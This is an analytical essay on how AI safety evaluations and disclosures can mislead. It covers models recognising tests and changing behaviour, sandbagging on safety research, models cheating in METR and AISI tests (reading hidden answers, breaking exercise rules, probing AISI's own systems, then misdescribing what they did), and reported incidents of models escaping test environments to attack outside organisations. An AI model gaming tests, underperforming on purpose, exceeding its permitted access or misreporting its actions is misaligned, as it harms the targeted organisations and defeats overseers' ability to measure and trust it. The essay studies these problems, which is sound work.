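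The number of remarks a model makes about being tested may also rise for less worrying reasons. Unofficial notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, titled *Evaluation Awareness*, report that the model made about 30% more of these remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and different wording in those refusals, not to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

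Anthropic has since added a measurement that doesn't depend on what the model writes. An investigator examines each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares the latest results.

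| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The trend extends to a smaller Anthropic model and to Chinese models. In its June 2026 card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model voiced significantly more awareness of being tested than earlier models did. In the same month, Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported a finding by the laboratory Neo Research that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly American levels within a few months. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the models that could recognise tests included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

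These percentages aren't directly comparable because they measure different things. Apollo counted written remarks, the UK institute also measured correct identifications, and Anthropic's newer score requires a connection to a choice. The newsletter Latent Space relayed a figure of 65% for Mythos 5.1, which is the share of long coding environments in which the model mentioned a grader. A model can expect somebody to grade its code without suspecting a safety test. The changes within each series are more informative, and most are increases.

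### Recognising a test and acting on it

An AI model can recognise a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been within the limit. *Eval-unawareness ≠ Eval-invariance* calls this property *evaluation invariance* and argues that developers should measure it and train for it instead of concentrating on whether models recognise tests. Anthropic already asks for it in its document on how Claude should behave, which says that Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave consistently whether or not it is being tested.

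How often a model recognises tests doesn't show whether its test results make it look safer or less safe than it is. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests, and misbehaves in 4% of those it takes to be real. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1.6%. If it takes all real use to be real, its true rate is 4%, so the test makes it look safer than it is. If the 1% and 4% are swapped and the model still recognises 80% of tests, its measured rate is 3.4% and its true rate is 1%, so the test makes it look less safe than it is.

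Experiments on models' written reasoning suggest that awareness of being tested often improves behaviour. In work by Apollo and OpenAI that Hobbhahn describes, researchers deleted passages where a model's reasoning mentioned a test, and the model then acted covertly more often. When they inserted such passages into reasoning that had lacked them, it acted covertly less often. The effect was clear but far from complete. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may have had several motives, or that deleting the words didn't remove the awareness behind them. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), by researchers from the same two organisations, states that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

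Anthropic weakened Opus 4.6's internal representation of being tested. This modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and had little effect on other tests. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, quotes two explanations from Anthropic. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would also check a real criminal's request and refuse it. Mowshowitz thought it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which was right. The intervention also had little effect on awareness that the model didn't put into words, so removing awareness altogether may have a larger effect than the experiment showed.

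*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test that gives models an obvious opportunity to take a forbidden shortcut. When the instructions included a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53% of attempts instead of 57%. Fable 5.2 looks like a large improvement even without the line, but part of that may be because it more often recognises such set-ups. It still exploited a weak grader on an ordinary coding task. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

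OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six models did worse in the tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often wrote down a wrong idea of what the test was measuring. For example, a model that thinks a test is about persistence might push past a warning it would have obeyed for a real customer.

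Harder situations in the tests could partly explain the result of the comparison with real use. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for substantially improved its behaviour if the description was right and substantially worsened it if the description was wrong. This may also explain peralice's result, because the added line identified the task to Fable 5.2 as a benchmark and roughly described what it measured.

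A model may also behave worse because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. That seems to have happened in the 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems that they mistook for simulations. A fairly safe model could therefore look dangerous in a test that it recognises as harmless fiction.

For someone reading a system card, whether awareness of being tested made the model behave better or worse matters more than the percentage of transcripts that show awareness. cheema complains that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The complaint seems fair, because a score of 6 or more shows that the model's suspicion of a test was connected to some choice, but that choice might have been to refuse a dangerous request or to ignore an alarm that looked fake.

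### The tester as imitator

Measuring how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour requires some situations that the model takes to be real. If the behaviour is dangerous, most of those situations have to be faked. This reverses the usual roles, because the test imitates real use and the model is the one that may be fooled.

Realistic detail is harder for a tester to produce than for a real company. The company already has years of consistent emails, accounts and software because it needed them to do business, while a tester would have to invent them all. *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* argues that the difference is largest where the stakes are highest, since the most important tasks tend to involve the most information. The tester has to get every relevant detail right, and one inconsistency may be enough to reveal the test. Realistic detail therefore meets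 the condition for a separating signal. A regulator would like this kind of signal from safe developers, but here it helps the model tell whether it is being tested.

Hobbhahn says building good tests now takes Apollo much longer, because it has to make the model believe the situation is real. Accurate details aren't always enough to convince a model, because models hold false beliefs. In one test, Apollo wanted OpenAI's o4-mini to believe something about its successor. The model insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5 and didn't recognise the name o4, so Apollo had to rebuild the whole set-up around what the model found plausible.

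Testers can save much of this effort by building tests from real conversations, which already look realistic. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI removes identifying details from recent conversations with users and has a new model continue them. The method probably works best for everyday requests, which make up most of the data. It works less well for situations that no model has yet faced, such as a task that customers will hand over only once a model is capable enough to do it.

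A developer can make real use look more like tests, rather than the reverse, for instance by withholding the same kinds of information in both. *If This Were a Test* considers this worth trying but doubts that it will work for the most important tasks, since a model can't, for example, run a company without knowing about it. Restricting information only during tests would be worse than useless, because the model could then recognize real use by the presence of that information. The piece also rejects adding deliberate mistakes to real situations. A developer can add only the mistakes it has thought of, and it can't safely corrupt information that the task depends on.

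A test can be accurate even if the model suspects it is being tested, as long as the model is equally suspicious in real use. The researcher Igor Ivanov says that he has built alignment tests that models can't distinguish from real use, and that he would accept models suspecting a test during real use as a side effect. In the earlier example, the model misbehaved in 1% of suspected tests and 4% of other situations. If it also suspected a test 80% of the time in real use, its true rate would be 1.6%, the same as its measured rate. The measured rate would stop being accurate if users later found a way to convince the model that they were real.

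Developers could also reduce what models learn about tests. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, proposes removing descriptions of particular tests and oversight methods from the text that potentially dangerous models learn from. Cam is confident this would be somewhat useful, but says the argument rests heavily on intuition and wants experiments before anyone formally recommends the change. Even without those descriptions, a model could still notice inconsistencies in a test scenario, such as company accounts that don't add up.

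Another approach is to test whether a model can recognise its situation at all. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* uses such tests to support the argument that a model that fails them is very unlikely to be able to deceive its developer in real use. The paper applies this argument to the newest Gemini models at the time. The argument becomes harder to make as models get better at recognising when they are being tested, and a model that passes these tests may still be safe.

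Better AI can help testers by writing more convincing documents and playing the part of customers or colleagues, but it can also help the models being tested notice more of the remaining inconsistencies. Kovařík and colleagues compare this to a kind of AI training in which one program produces fakes while another learns to detect them. They suggest that making realistic tests could become easy, prohibitively difficult or something in between.

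The evidence so far is mixed. Replaying real conversations has probably made realistic tests of ordinary chat much cheaper. For long tasks in which a model uses tools and searches through files, models' ability to recognise tests seems to be improving faster than the tests' realism, although no one has measured both over time. A tester may therefore learn more from a few convincing tests than from many obvious ones. Suppose the same budget buys either 1,000 tests, of which the model recognises 95%, or 100 tests, of which it recognises 20%. The larger set contains 50 unrecognised tests that could reveal bad behaviour, and the smaller set contains 80.

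Outside evaluators have the hardest task. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence from real use is less vulnerable to models that behave differently in tests, but also that developers usually can't share private conversations with outside researchers. An outside evaluator then has to simulate real use itself or rely on results from the developer whose safety claim it is checking.

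## Capability scores and disclosures that overstate, understate or omit

An evaluator that has to rely on a developer's own results needs to know which way the developer would like them to err. Every developer wants its model to behave well in a safety test, but it can be tempted to either overstate or understate the model's capabilities. A high capability score helps sell the model, while a low score on a test of dangerous skills may spare the developer safeguards that its own policy or a regulator would otherwise require. Sometimes the same score matters to both customers and regulators. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) advertised a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of browser attacks. That score attracts companies that want to find flaws in their own code and worries officials who have to keep such tools away from criminals.

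### What a failure leaves open

An honest success sets a lower bound on a model's ability, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound. If a model fails all 100 attempts at a task, its success rate is probably below 3%, but only with the instructions, tools and time it was given.

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much test software can affect a capability score. Its simple games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 7.8% on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the test software. After every move, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters,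 the software also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had old material summarised instead of deleted, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol also solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for the fault, because the low score was embarrassing. A developer whose model scores poorly on a test of weapons knowledge has no such reason. It could leave the memory settings unchanged, report the score accurately and stay below the threshold for stricter safeguards.

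The model may also fail because it isn't trying, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) discussed evidence of this in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. He now thinks he was wrong to consider it rather paranoid to check whether AI models would sabotage safety research, and wrong to expect that any sabotage would be obvious from their written reasoning. If a model can underperform on one kind of task without being detected, a low score on another kind is weaker evidence that it lacks the skill.

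### Three measurements of one model

The lower bound holds only if the model succeeded without cheating. METR ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, before the public release. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time.

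METR says a model cheats when it improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In some runs, for example, it obtained hidden information about the answers. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR treated the runs in which it cheated.

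| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't regard any of these as a robust measurement. A smaller example shows why no treatment is clearly right. Suppose a model attempts 100 long tasks and cheats on 50 of them. Of the other 50, it solves 20 and fails 30. Counting the cheating as failure gives a success rate of 20%, and counting it as success gives 70%. The rate without cheating could be anywhere between the two, because nobody knows how many of the cheated tasks the model could have solved properly. Leaving out those tasks gives 20 out of 50, or 40%. That would be a fair estimate if the model cheated at random, but a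 model probably cheats more on tasks it finds hard, in which case 40% is too high. In METR's case, leaving out the runs with cheating also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The 11.3-hour figure would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from a competitor. The 270-hour figure would be nearly seven working weeks. Someone could accurately quote the lower figure to play the model down or the higher one to sell it. METR published all three figures with its reasons for distrusting them, so such selective quoting would be hard to hide.

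METR still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research and wasn't far ahead of other leading models. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion was reasonable, but it no longer relied mainly on METR's own measurement. The trend is also poor evidence against a sudden jump in capabilities, which outside tests are partly meant to detect.

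### Five models that cheated

METR notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so one evaluator's result might be specific to its own tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same behaviour in quite different tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which AISI published in July 2026, covers cybersecurity exercises in which a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. Each exercise limits what the model may attack and how. AISI defines cheating as going outside those limits, or doing something the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut the task wasn't meant to allow. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, and nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

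AISI used another AI model as a monitor to read the whole record of each run, including the tested model's reasoning and actions, and mark any step that broke the rules. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cases that people had identified by hand to estimate how many the monitor missed. AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures.

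| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. Chance alone could move that rate by about three percentage points either way, so the order of the three OpenAI models means little. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thinks the details of training matter more.

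The methods ranged from looking up solutions online to attacking systems that weren't part of the exercise. AISI had set up one exercise wrongly, which made it impossible, and a model attempting it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own test systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. AISI thinks it could have worked against a less secure system.

When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described a forbidden action as allowed, though AISI thinks they may sometimes have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was no more reliable. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant step in 87% of cases, because the model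 determines when to write it. Some models considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

These rates also limit how far cheating could have inflated the scores. If 12.6% of a model's runs involve cheating, the cheating can add at most 12.6 percentage points to the success rate, and only if every attempt works, nobody notices and the model would have failed otherwise. AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated successfully in those results, though this covers only cheating that AISI is able to recognise. The checking takes time, and AISI worries that outside evaluators won't have enough of it if developers release models faster.

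### Which set-up to report

Developers can shift a score much further than 12.6 points without anyone breaking a rule. After OpenAI complained about ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, defended its software on the grounds that it had used one standard set-up for every company to make comparisons fair, The Decoder reported. From September, ARC Prize also tested models in a set-up adapted to their developer's features. For OpenAI's models, the adapted set-up keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long records.

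| Model | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games, tested by OpenAI) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and Mowshowitz (2026) relays the figures for its successor in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. GPT-6 Astra's best adapted run was also cheaper than its best standard one, at about $19,000 against $26,000, so the higher score didn't come from spending more. The score also depends on how much reasoning the tester allows, and in the standard set-up GPT-6 Astra scored only 17.5% on the "low" setting. Someone could truthfully report anything from 17.5% to 99.9% for the same model on the same benchmark.

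ARC Prize thinks the two set-ups measure different things. The standard one compares models under equal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapted one measures what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it, which is closer to what a customer buys. The adapted score is also more relevant to judging danger, since a criminal would use the tools too. If ARC-AGI-3 measured a dangerous skill and the threshold for extra safeguards were 75%, GPT-6.2 Astra would fall below it in one set-up and far above it in the other.

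A score can mislead readers when it appears without its set-up, or beside a score from a different set-up. OpenAI put the 99.9% in the opening paragraph of its launch page. The gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is about 55 points on the standard set-up, which is still a very large improvement, but comparing the 99.9% with Sol's official 7.8% makes it look like 92. ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day of the launch, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, and promised to label each kind in future. But its summary table, *Results*, gives GPT-6.2 a single score of 100.00% and doesn't name the set-up.

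### The best of twenty-seven

Developers can also run a test many times and report the best result. The clearest documented case comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone could type a request, read answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. Companies and journalists took the resulting ranking seriously. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied about two million of these contests between 243 models.

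"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that the leaderboard site Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten versions raised the published score by about 100 points. The site also didn't guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

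Part of such a gain can come from luck. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each measured score by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will on average be about 20 points too high, so a rival that submits one version of an equally good model will look about 20 points worse. If the versions differ in quality and the company releases the winner, some of its lead is real, and choosing the best version is ordinary product development. But a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much of the lead is luck.

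Private testing also helps a company by entering its models in more contests, which lets it collect more of the requests that visitors type. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70%, its success rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data.

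Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which had entered its own models and felt that the site was treating them unfairly. The researchers acknowledge that this gave them a motive to find fault, but picking the highest of many uncertain scores inflates the result regardless of who points it out. They asked the site to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on how many versions a company could test at once, suggesting three. With either reform, a reader could discount a score for the number of attempts behind it, such as by subtracting 20 points for the 27 versions in the example above.

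### Why silence should give bad news away

Economists have an argument that hiding bad results shouldn't work. Suppose five developers run the same safety test, where a higher score means safer, and score 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Customers know the five scores but not who got which, and they pay each developer according to the score they expect. If nobody publishes, they expect 50 from everyone, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. Customers then know that the other four average 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too, and the average of the remaining three falls to 30. The developer with 50 publishes next, then the one with 30, and customers can work out the last score without seeing it. Economists call this *unravelling*.

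Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example in which an AI adviser harms the defender it wants to help. The defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker doesn't know which. Without the adviser, the attacker makes a minor attack, and the defender gets a payoff of 2 either way. The adviser knows the truth and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the adviser will prove it, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. But an attacker that hears nothing can conclude that the defender is weak. It then makes a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff is therefore −3.5 with the adviser, compared with 2 without it.

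Unravelling helps the attacker here. It would help customers and regulators too, since they also want to know who is weak. But it depends on several premises that often don't hold for safety claims.

*Developers can withhold a result but can't fake one.* If nobody can check the scores, all five developers will claim 90 and customers will go back to expecting 50. Test results that nobody outside the company can repeat are fairly close to uncheckable.

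*Receivers know that the developer has a result.* Suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having run the test and can't prove that it hasn't. Because a silent developer may have nothing to report, those that scored 10 or 30 can stay silent too, and customers expect a score of about 41 from any silent developer. The developer that scored 10 is then paid as if it had scored about four times as much. If 90% of developers have run the test, customers expect only about 24 from a silent developer, so the one that scored 30 publishes after all. The same problem arises in ARC Prize's table, which has a dash instead of an ARC-AGI-3 score for several models, including Claude Opus 5.5. A reader can't tell from a dash whether the model did badly or nobody ran the test.

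Publishing can itself harm a developer, because a full account of a security test may help attackers or reveal trade secrets. If that harm is equivalent to losing 15 points, the developers with 10 and 30 points both stay silent, and customers can't tell them apart.

People may disagree about which test results are good. For example, customers may want a model to score high on a test of hacking skill, while regulators may want it to score low. A developer might then withhold the score either because its model is too weak to sell or because it is strong enough to need safeguards.

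*Receivers notice omissions and assume the worst.* An expert who reads every system card may notice that a test from the last one is missing, but most customers won't.

Treating silence as a sign of weakness assumes that nobody can commit to silence in advance. In Mattsson and colleagues' example, an adviser that had promised never to reveal anything would restore the payoff of 2, because its silence would no longer mean weakness. A developer could adopt a policy of publishing no details of its security arrangements, good or bad, and a fair receiver shouldn't hold that against it. But if the developer makes an exception for a flattering result, receivers can again treat its silence as a sign of weakness.

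The argument therefore works best for a well-known test that an outsider runs on every model, and worst for the private tests from which receivers would learn the most. Nobody outside Chatbot Arena could draw conclusions from 26 missing scores until Singh and colleagues showed that the scores existed.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Developers sometimes publish bad news without being asked. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Stanciuc (2026) summarises both cases in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

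Unravelling is at best a partial explanation for Anthropic's disclosure. Before July, few people outside the companies would have read anything into a developer's silence about escaped AI agents, because they had no reason to think there was anything to report. The risk of being exposed by a victim probably mattered more, since an organisation that has suffered a break-in may discover it and tell the public, as Hugging Face did alongside OpenAI. Once the first case was public, customers and regulators had a reason to ask other developers whether the same thing had happened to them, and silence became more suspicious. Anthropic's disclosure fits that pattern, but it would also fit a company that reports such incidents on principle, and the disclosure alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

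Incidents without a victim are a better test of a company's candour. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 Sol reported that in about 1 in 400 coding tasks taken from its employees' work, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as inventing research results. The rate was higher than the previous model's, and outsiders could hardly have discovered it. Transformer credited OpenAI for the admission but doubted that users could supervise the model as closely as the company advised. METR saw it as a reassuring sign about OpenAI's safety practices that the company had detected and shared such faults.

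A company can also use a disclosure in its marketing. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to attack. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra did this in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without the released product's safeguards. A drop that large is probably a real improvement in that kind of situation. But OpenAI wrote the test after the incident, ran it and chose to publish the result, so the result is weak evidence about kinds of failure that haven't happened yet.

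The disclosures were also incomplete, in the European Commission's view. Its AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since August. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after deciding that the documents they had published voluntarily weren't enough, according to a Euronews report of 14 October relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any EU-based organisations. A company that admits an incident still chooses which facts to publish, and readers can draw conclusions from a missing fact only if they think to ask about it.

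On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. The AI Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers have contested the Act's reach in these cases. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

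### The price of candour

A developer watching these events might conclude that it is safer to say nothing. That depends on what happens to companies that hide an incident. Take a company with yearly sales of €10 billion, which can be fined at most €300 million. Suppose the regulator imposes that fine for every serious incident it learns of, and discovers 20% of those that companies conceal. Reporting an incident then costs the company €300 million, while concealing it costs €60 million on average. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would have to keep the fine for reported incidents below €60 million, a fifth of the fine for concealed incidents it discovers.

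This argument supports reducing the fine for companies that report an incident, but not waiving it. The organisations that the AI agents attacked had done nothing to deserve it, and a company that escapes punishment by confessing has less reason to prevent the next attack. If precautions costing 40 million would have prevented the incident, a fine of 50 million for a reported incident makes them worthwhile and still leaves reporting cheaper than concealment. If the precautions cost 80 million, no fine for a reported incident can achieve both at a detection rate of 20%, because a careless company can always conceal the incident at an expected cost of 60 million. The regulator would first have to discover more than about 27% of hidden incidents.

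Reputation and lawsuits change these figures in ways that are hard to estimate. A company that expects a frank report to increase customers' trust may publish it even if the fine is slightly higher than the expected cost of hiding, while one that expects lawsuits from victims may not.

The Commission hasn't fined anyone, and investigating how a company assessed its risks is different from punishing it for admitting that something went wrong. If the Commission ends up being more lenient because of the disclosures, other developers may learn that candour helps them. If the public record shows only that two companies published incidents and then faced investigation, developers may conclude that candour hurts them, whatever the Commission intended. It would help if the Commission said in advance how much disclosure would reduce a penalty, since developers have to decide what to publish before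 they know how it will react.

Reducing penalties for companies that report dangers does not stop others from avoiding looking for dangers so that they can't be punished for knowing about them. A regulator can address this by making inadequate monitoring itself an offence. The AI Office has taken a step in that direction by asking the two companies how they monitor their models.

If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning admits to cheating, the model may learn either to stop cheating or to stop mentioning it. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models this way, because avoiding it reduces the pressure on them to conceal their intentions.

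## Safety cases: which parts of the argument can be faked

A test result or an admitted incident doesn't show that a model is safe until somebody explains how it relates to the danger in question. In a safety case, the developer writes down that explanation, and an unsafe developer can fake it as well as the evidence.

Britain introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other dangerous industries later adopted them. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) write in *LLMs as Judges* that the safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents.

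### A small safety case

A safety case divides a *top claim* into *sub-claims*. The *argument* explains why the top claim follows if the sub-claims are true, and *evidence*, such as a test result, supports the sub-claims. The case also includes any *assumptions*, which are stated without proof. Engineers often draw the case as a tree, with claims in rectangles and evidence in circles.

Suppose a company wants to show that its AI model can't give dangerous help to an untrained criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and AISI, sets out a way to argue this. The company works out how such attacks happen, chooses test tasks that stand in for them, decides how to run the tests and reports the results. A small version might look like this:

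- Top claim: for the next six months, the model can't significantly help an untrained criminal break into a hospital's network.
- Sub-claim 1: such a criminal would need the model to find a flaw in the hospital's software or write an attack on it.
- Sub-claim 2: a model that could do either would solve at least some of 50 practice tasks.
- Sub-claim 3: in the tests, the model had tools at least as good as a criminal's, and it tried its best.
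- Sub-claim 4: it solved none of the 50 tasks.
- Assumptions: nobody steals the model and trains it further, and nobody releases much better tools within the six months.

Only sub-claim 4 is a test result. The other three are the reasons that failing the tasks counts as evidence, and a reader who looks only at the score accepts them on trust.

The costs below are invented, on the scale used earlier, where being believed is worth 100.

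| Part of the case | Cost to a safe developer | Cost to an unsafe developer | How the unsafe developer gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose and diagrams | 1 | 1 | An AI model drafts them |
| Analysis of possible attacks, and assumptions | 15 | 1 | It copies a plausible list from someone else's case |
| The company's own tests | 10 | 12 | It gives the model poor tools and reports the failures |
| Tests by outsiders, who choose the tasks and tools | 20 | 150 | It has to hide the model's skill from people looking for it |

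Without the outsiders' tests, the honest case costs 26 and the fake one costs 14, because working out how attacks happen takes more effort than copying a list. With the tests, the honest case costs 46 and the fake one costs 164, so the safety case separates safe developers from unsafe ones.

However, an unsafe developer only has to fake the parts that are false. Suppose its model does fail every programming task, but is very good at writing emails that trick hospital staff into giving up their passwords. If the company leaves such emails out of its analysis, it can run all the tests honestly. It then pays 1 + 1 + 10 + 20 = 32, less than the honest developer pays. The outsiders' tests will deter this company only if the outsiders also question its list of attacks.

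### The Nimrod

The best-known failed safety case, for the British military aircraft Nimrod, also left out the danger that mattered. On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed hot pipe, as Haddon-Cave (2013), the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, recalled in a speech. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* notes that design changes made in 1969, 1979 and 1989 all contributed, and that earlier incidents should have served as a warning.

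*The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that BAE Systems and a team at the Ministry of Defence drew up the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave later told the "Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference that the work had produced "a large amount of paper which said that the aircraft was safe". The safety case missed the risk of a catastrophic fire. He called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that proper care in preparing it would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

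The people involved hadn't necessarily set out to deceive anyone. Haddon-Cave blamed incompetence, complacency and cynicism, and above all a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. If the people writing the safety case already believed its top claim, it could only be paperwork. The consultancy fees for the main part were more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, yet the safety case carried almost no information about whether the aircraft was safe. Having an independent adviser didn't help either.

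### AI as author and reviewer

A company could now produce a similar volume of documents at very little cost. *SmartGSN* (2024) presents an online tool that uses GPT-4o or GPT-4 Turbo to draft a safety case from a standard argument pattern and facts about the system.

It is less clear whether such drafts are any good. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), the NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman found fourteen works on the subject, only eight of which had studied how well the idea worked. In one study, an AI model produced more than half of the doubts that people had raised about an argument concerning the Large Hadron Collider. But such examples were published before the models' training ended, so the model might have been repeating its training data. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated that these tools work. They also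 pointed out that the hard part of writing a safety case is the thinking, which an engineer may be tempted to skip when a machine supplies the text.

In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), the safety engineer Robin Bloomfield reports having Gemini Pro translate 285 claims from real safety cases into a logical notation. About 13% of the translations lost or changed the claim's meaning. One omitted the words "necessary to support safe operations". An honest developer could publish a case with such errors without noticing, especially because the drafts are persuasive.

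Reviewers may not catch the errors. Yu and colleagues cite an old complaint that reviewers of very long cases end up commenting on the presentation, because finding the argument among hundreds of pages is so tiring. When Yu and colleagues tried AI models as reviewers, the models were useful assistants but sometimes invented problems or made comments too general to act on.

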